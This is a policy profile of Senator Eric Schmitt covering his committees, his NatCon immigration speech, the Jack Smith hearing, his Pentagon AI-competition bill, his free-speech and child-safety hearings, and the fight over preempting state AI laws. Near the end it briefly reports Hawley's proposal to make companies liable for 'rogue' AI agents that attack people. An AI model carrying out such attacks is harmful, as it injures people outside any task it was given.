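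The chair's main power is deciding which bills get a hearing or a markup, and when. The chair also has more staff than other members and the largest say in choosing witnesses. But on Commerce, the chair generally cannot issue a subpoena without either the ranking member's agreement or a committee vote, according to *Democrats Flip the Senate*, a briefing by the law firm Jenner & Block. An ordinary member can write bills, question witnesses, offer amendments and trade votes, but cannot make the committee's leaders schedule anything. In 2027 Schmitt will depend on a Democratic chair to take up his bills. Seniority counts most in choosing the chair, which favors Maria Cantwell of Washington, who led the committee in 2023 and 2024.

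Some AI bills go to committees other than Commerce. Judiciary handles copyright, patents, antitrust, criminal law and most questions about who can sue whom. In the 119th Congress it has separate subcommittees for intellectual property and for privacy, technology and the law, according to POPVOX, a website that tracks Congress. Schmitt's own subcommittee is a natural place for disputes over AI and free speech. Armed Services deals with the military's use of AI, including autonomous weapons, mostly through the annual defense authorization bill. Congress passes a version of that bill nearly every year, so AI provisions in it are more likely to become law than most standalone AI bills. Schmitt sits on all three committees, so he can work on AI even when Commerce does not take it up.

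### Place in the Republican Party

In the Missouri Senate, Schmitt had a reputation as one of the more bipartisan Republicans, and his laws on fines and ticket quotas had support from left and right. In Washington, he has been a close ally of Trump. In February 2025, after Trump called Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, a "dictator" and blamed Ukraine for the war, Schmitt said Zelenskyy should "stop lecturing" Trump. ABC News found no other Republican senator who seemed to support both Trump and the premise of his remarks.

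Schmitt set out his broader views on September 2, 2025, at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington. National conservatives want government to protect a country's national and religious traditions, and they generally favor less immigration. The conference had once seemed fringe, but by 2025 the movement was the Republican Party's dominant ideological force, according to AP's *National conservatism asserts its dominance in Trump's Washington*.

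In his speech "What Is an American?", Schmitt argued against the idea that believing in certain principles makes someone American. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, published the prepared text as *Sen. Schmitt at NatCon 5* (2025). Schmitt praised the founders' ideas, including free speech and self-government, but said they become real only when "rooted in a people and embodied in a way of life". If Kazakhstan copied the US Constitution, he said, it would not become America, because it would still be full of Kazakhstanis. He described the United States as a homeland that settlers and pioneers had built for their descendants, calling it "our birthright, our heritage, our destiny."

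Schmitt applied this view to immigration, saying that older conservatives had objected to illegal immigration only because it was illegal and had welcomed the same thing through legal channels. His main example was the H-1B visa, which lets employers hire skilled foreign workers. He said the country should attract "the truly exceptional few", but that companies used the program to replace Americans with cheaper and more compliant workers. This part of his case does not depend on his account of national identity, because someone who thinks that anybody can become American could still object to a visa that lowers wages.

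Supporters and critics agreed that the speech was about who counts as American. The Federalist's *Let's Stop Repeating The Liberal Line That America Is A 'Proposition.'* (2025) called it "powerful" and said that not everyone can become an American. An opinion piece in the Philadelphia Inquirer, *Sorry, racists, but American exceptionalism isn't genetic* (2025), called it "a hodgepodge of contradictions, racism, and antisemitic tropes" and said that the country is exceptional because of its promise of equality under the law. The journalist David Corn heard "implied white supremacy" in it. Critics also noted that Schmitt employed Nate Hochman, whom Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign had fired over a video containing a symbol used by neo-Nazis. Hochman promoted the speech online. Schmitt's office did not reply when The Guardian asked whether Hochman had helped write it.

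Much of the argument was over the line "America does not belong to them. It belongs to us." *When Senator Schmitt Says "America Belongs to Us," Who Is "Us"?* (The Fulcrum, 2025) argues that he was separating those who belong from those who get "erased". In the prepared text, "them" refers to people who tear down statues and insult American traditions, so the line is about politics rather than ancestry. Some accounts also quote Schmitt as saying that America belongs to "only us", but that phrase is not in the prepared text. The closest wording is "a way of life that is ours, and only ours".

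But the critics have a stronger case against the speech as a whole. Schmitt called Americans "the sons and daughters of the Christian pilgrims" from Europe. Taken literally, this leaves out Native Americans, the descendants of enslaved Africans and most families who came from Asia or Latin America. Native Americans appear in the speech mainly as the settlers' enemies. Schmitt did not say that descent should determine citizenship, and his own ancestors came from Germany in the 1840s, long after the founding. He never explained whether or how a newcomer today could become one of "us".

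A year later Schmitt drew national attention for a mistake. On September 29, 2026, the Judiciary Committee questioned Jack Smith, the former special counsel who had investigated Trump's handling of classified documents and his attempts to overturn the 2020 election. As attorney general, Schmitt had supported one of those attempts, the Texas lawsuit. He asked Smith whether he had attended a basketball game between the Golden State Warriors and the Atlanta Hawks on February 3, 2024 (Easley, 2026, *The Jack Smith Hearing Is A Complete Disaster For Republicans*). Schmitt was trying to suggest that Smith had gone to Atlanta to coordinate with Fani Willis, the local prosecutor who had brought a separate case against Trump in Georgia.

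Smith denied being at the game. Schmitt accused him of perjury and called him "a total dirtbag". Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, then used her own time to establish that Smith had been in Maryland that day, watching the University of Iowa's women's team, the Hawkeyes. She told Schmitt that he "should have looked at it more carefully", and the two argued. Smith's denial was true, and without the trip to Atlanta, Schmitt's suggestion of collusion lost its basis. When reporters questioned him afterward, Schmitt called Smith a liar, according to Raw Story's *MAGA senator throws tantrum after epic gaffe in Jack Smith hearing* (2026).

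## Work on technology and artificial intelligence in the Senate

Schmitt's main bill on artificial intelligence deals with the companies that sell it to the Pentagon. On the Commerce Committee, his questions about technology have mostly concerned censorship, children and competition with China and Europe.

### The Pentagon's AI and cloud contracts

The Pentagon rents much of its computing power from cloud providers, which store data and run programs in their own data centers. Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon share contracts worth up to $9 billion to build its cloud network. In December 2024, Schmitt and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who serves with him on the Armed Services Committee, introduced the Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act. In *Senator Schmitt and Senator Warren Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Encourage Resiliency, Competition* (2024), his office said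 the bill offered "meaningful regulation" to help smaller companies compete.

The bill expired with the 118th Congress a month later, and Schmitt and Senator Elizabeth Warren reintroduced it in May 2025. Two Democrats and a Republican introduced it in the House, according to *Warren, Schmitt Renew Bipartisan Fight for More Competition in Pentagon's AI* (2025), from Warren's office. Warren mainly objected that a few Silicon Valley companies dominated the market, which raised costs and endangered security. In *Senator Schmitt Renews Bipartisan Push to Support AI, Cloud Computing Innovation*, Schmitt agreed that the market was concentrated but put more emphasis on new defense companies, which he said "face steep barriers to entry".

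The bill would require the Pentagon to award contracts competitively whenever it buys cloud computing, data infrastructure or foundation models, which are general-purpose AI models. It covers models with at least a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), a threshold low enough to include nearly every major commercial model. The Pentagon would also have to lower barriers for small businesses and favor systems that work across several cloud providers, unless doing so was infeasible or would endanger national security.

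The government would keep exclusive rights to access and use its data. Companies would need permission to use data the Pentagon gave them for AI work, and those that broke the rule could face fines or lose their contracts. Senior purchasing officials could waive the data rules for national security, but would have to record which company got the waiver and why.

Both senators' offices have described the bill as applying to companies with at least $50 million a year in Pentagon contracts. The U.S. Congress' *Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act of 2025* (2025) is broader. It applies the threshold only to its ban on using government data to train or improve a company's commercial products, and its requirement for competitive awards has no minimum. A company meets the threshold if it signed at least $50 million in contracts in any single one of the previous five fiscal years, so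 one that signed $60 million in 2022 and nothing since would still be subject to the ban in 2027.

The bill's text would require the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's top military officer, to report on competition in the AI market by January 15, 2027, and then annually for four years. The offices instead described this as a report every four years. Each report would list the waivers, and the Pentagon would have to publish a version of it.

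Federal law already requires competition for most contracts, but agencies can skip it in some cases, such as when only one supplier can do the work. Schmitt and Warren's bill lists no such exception. The bill would make it harder for officials to stay with a familiar supplier out of habit, but it could also slow urgent purchases. Competition does not guarantee that small companies win, since the four companies that share the cloud contracts are among the largest in the industry.

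The standalone bill has not left the Armed Services Committee, according to the bill tracker PolicySoup's *S. 1775 (119th) Passage Likelihood*. But in June 2026 the committee put parts of it, including a competition requirement, into its annual defense authorization bill, according to the *Executive Summary of the FY 27 NDAA* from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office. By mid-October the full House had passed its own defense bill, while the Senate's had passed only in committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). The defense bill is the best chance for any of Schmitt's AI proposals to become law, but at that point the Senate provision still had to survive negotiations between the two chambers.

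### "Shut Your App"

In October 2025 Schmitt presided over a Commerce Committee hearing called "Shut Your App: How Uncle Sam Jawboned Big Tech Into Silencing Americans". He opened with a passage from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, in which people hand their thinking over to machines in the hope of becoming free, but this "permitted other men with machines to enslave them".

Schmitt used the passage to warn about control of speech. He cited arrests for speech offenses in Britain, the European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies. He described a threat from people who control technology. His prepared remarks, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Schmitt: The First Amendment is the Beating Heart of Our Constitution*, did not mention AI or the possibility that people could lose control of it.

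Schmitt told the hearing that *Missouri v. Biden* had uncovered a "vast censorship regime". By then, the Supreme Court had thrown out the injunction without deciding whether officials had violated the First Amendment. He also said that Big Tech "was censoring long before Presidential jawboning", and cited the platforms' suppression of a 2020 story about Hunter Biden's laptop. This weakens his case against the Biden administration, because companies that were already removing such posts may have continued without pressure. But it supports his argument that restraining officials would not be enough.

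The Censorship Accountability Act, one of two bills of his that Schmitt promoted as remedies, would let people sue federal officials who violate their right to free speech. People seeking damages for a past violation would not need to show that it was likely to happen again, a requirement that was the main obstacle for the plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri*. They would still have to prove that an official, and not a platform's own policy, caused the restriction on their speech.

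The COLLUDE Act would remove liability protection from platforms that suppress lawful speech at the government's request. If officials bullied the companies into removing posts, as Schmitt says, the bill would punish the companies for giving in, though the risk of losing that protection might give them a reason to refuse.

### Children and social media

At a Commerce hearing on January 15, 2026, Schmitt questioned researchers about screen time and the algorithms that choose what children see. He divided the problems of social media into crime, harm to children and Section 230, the platforms' liability shield. He said companies that become "publishers, not platforms" should lose that shield, according to *Senator Schmitt Questions Witnesses About the Dangers Posed by Excessive Screentime* (2026), from his office.

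Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 partly so that websites could remove offensive posts without becoming liable for the ones they left up. The law does not distinguish between publishers and platforms, so Schmitt was proposing to change it, though he presented the change as the law's original purpose.

Schmitt asked why YouTube showed so many ads with videos for young children. Jenny Radesky, a pediatrician at the University of Michigan, said that exhausted parents used YouTube to occupy their children, which created a large market for ads. She added that some YouTubers were teaching others to make AI-generated nursery rhymes for the same market. Schmitt then asked how this differed from the cereal ads he had seen during Saturday morning cartoons. Jared Cooney Horvath, who directs an education consultancy, answered that children used to all watch the same programs, whereas algorithms now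 select videos and ads for each child.

Schmitt also asked whether companies knowingly designed addictive features. Jean Twenge, a psychologist at San Diego State University, said they did, and that TikTok's internal research showed it was especially effective on children and young teenagers. She has also linked heavier TikTok use to depression. That link alone does not show which causes the other, and researchers disagree about how much social media has contributed to the rise in teenage depression. Horvath's point about personalized feeds does not depend on that dispute.

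Schmitt hoped for "broad bipartisan agreement" on protecting children. He thought this would be easier than regulating what adults see, because of the First Amendment. It may be easier politically, but children have free speech rights too. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. A law aimed at ads or addictive features might do better in court than one that restricts what children may read or watch.

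### Questions to Sam Altman

Schmitt's most direct questions about AI policy came on May 8, 2025, at a Commerce hearing on competition with China. The witnesses were Sam Altman of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD; Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power; and Brad Smith of Microsoft. Schmitt had one round of questions, according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025). He began by inviting Altman, who also grew up in St. Louis, to invest more there.

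He then asked what had "gone wrong in Europe". Altman said that European rules required a long process before companies could release a model, so users there got some products months later than everyone else. Schmitt did not ask what the process was meant to prevent or whether it worked.

Schmitt next asked about China. He estimated that its language models were two to six months behind American ones and its chips about two years behind. Altman had predicted that companies would increasingly design chips, models and products together, and Schmitt asked whether this would help the United States or let China catch up. Altman said America's strongest advantage was in products that people use every day, because companies learn from that use and improve the products. He acknowledged that this answer favored his own company.

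Schmitt spent the rest of his time on censorship. He worried that AI could end up "policing misinformation", and noted that the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology had listed the spread of misinformation as a risk in its voluntary AI standards. He wanted people to hear competing views and decide for themselves. Intrator responded by complaining about Europe's conflicting national rules, and Schmitt interrupted to say that he was asking about content.

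Altman agreed that people should not go to jail for what they say online, but he warned against treating AI like social media. He said that people mostly use chatbots alone and that adults should have a lot of freedom in how they use them. Schmitt's principle is harder to apply to a chatbot than to a social network, which can leave opposing posts up, because a chatbot has to compose an answer and its developer must decide how it handles a false claim. Schmitt's concern is still reasonable, since a government that could influence those decisions would affect what millions of people read. Two months later, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation from its guidance on AI risks.

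Other exchanges at the hearing addressed Schmitt's warning about Europe. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, said he knew of nobody on his side who wanted European-style approval before a model's release, but that most people accepted the need for some guardrails. Smith pointed out that many American companies follow European privacy law at home because Congress never passed a national privacy law. On influencing other countries' rules, he said "you cannot be in the game if you do nothing". If he is right, leaving AI unregulated could give Europe more influence over American companies.

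Cruz used his opening statement to attack Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Schmitt did not mention the order or state AI laws in his questions. Other Republicans did raise state laws. Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming asked about the effects of a "patchwork" of state rules, and Altman said that complying with 50 sets of rules would be very difficult. Cruz ended the hearing by asking the witnesses whether they would support a ten-year "learning period" for the states or some other form of federal preemption.

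### The AI moratorium and federal preemption

Federal preemption is the rule that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. In AI policy, the term usually refers to proposals for Congress to bar or limit state AI laws. Within weeks of the May hearing, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Cruz led the effort to pass this moratorium in the Senate, where his version tied it to federal broadband money.

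The moratorium divided Republicans. Its strongest Republican opponents in the Senate included Hawley, Rand Paul, Ron Johnson and Marsha Blackburn, according to The Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2025). Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors also objected. Blackburn agreed to a compromise that would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some state laws, but the deal collapsed during the final votes on the budget bill. She then joined Republican Susan Collins of Maine and two Democrats in offering an amendment to remove the moratorium, Inside Privacy reported.

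The Senate approved the amendment 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against it, so Schmitt voted to remove the moratorium. But so did Cruz, who had fought for the moratorium until the last minute, according to Axios' *New push for national AI rules likely after state ban fails* (2025). Once the compromise had failed, the moratorium's supporters had little to gain by voting to keep it. The 99 votes came from senators who opposed the idea, senators who disliked this version and at least one who still wanted it. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposed the moratorium, also warned against reading the result as near-unanimous opposition to preemption. In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (2025), Alvarez attributed the defeat to the way the moratorium's sponsors had drafted it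 for the budget bill. A vote on the five-year compromise would have revealed more about Schmitt's view, but the Senate never held one.

Efforts to preempt state AI laws soon resumed. In November 2025 Trump said the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI, and a month later he signed an executive order aimed at creating one. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would set national rules and block certain state AI laws for three years. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which generally favors business, argued that no preemption bill could pass without bipartisan support.

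General searches found no statement by Schmitt on state AI laws, preemption or the Senate's 2026 AI bills, though he may have made one. His earlier career does not reliably indicate his position either, because as attorney general he defended Missouri's authority against the federal government but also used state power to try to override school boards and counties.

Supporters of preemption want companies to face one predictable set of rules. R Street's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (January 2026) called for a temporary limit on some state laws while Congress worked out a national framework. Intrator had made a related point at the May hearing, saying that a company might spend heavily on a data center and then find that a state's rules kept it from using the center fully.

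In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), state lawmakers who opposed the Great American AI Act replied that it would "freeze a sweeping set of state laws" while the technology was changing quickly. They cited harm to children, workers and artists. This objection is strongest against a moratorium like the one proposed in 2025, which would have blocked state rules without replacing them with national ones. It is weaker against a bill that sets adequate federal rules, so its strength depends on what those rules require.

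### Hawley's case for new AI rules

Missouri's other senator, Josh Hawley, has been much more explicit. In 2025 he promised to do everything he could to "kill" the moratorium, as reported in NOTUS's *Hawley Says He'll 'Do Everything I Can to Kill' the AI Provision*. He worried about jobs as well as the power of technology companies. In remarks quoted by The Dispatch, he asked, "Are we going to have any more accountants in America?" and raised the same question about assistants and lawyers.

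In September 2026, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). At a hearing on September 30, Hawley called for new AI regulations and previewed a bill to make technology companies liable for attacks by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human help. Roll Call reported in *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) that this put him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

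The argument for liability is that companies profit from releasing an agent, while other people suffer much of the harm if it attacks them. If victims could sue, a developer would have more reason to test the agent and limit what it can do. Liability also avoids the delay that Altman complained about in Europe, because it does not require the government to approve a model before its release. But developers cannot foresee every use of their products, and the threat of large damages could discourage small companies more than big ones. That would work against Schmitt's aim of helping start-ups compete.

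Vice President JD Vance has made the usual argument against slowing down AI development, that China would not pause if the United States did. Schmitt's questions to Altman show that he also cares about staying ahead of China. But competition with China is a stronger argument against a pause than against liability, because a company can keep developing AI while paying for the damage it causes.

Schmitt and Hawley both distrust large technology companies. Schmitt has focused on companies that dominate military contracts or suppress speech, while Hawley has focused on what AI systems could do to jobs and public safety. Nothing in Schmitt's defense bill or his questions at the hearings rules out supporting Hawley's proposals. A liability bill would probably go to the Judiciary Committee, where both men sit, so Schmitt may have to vote on one.
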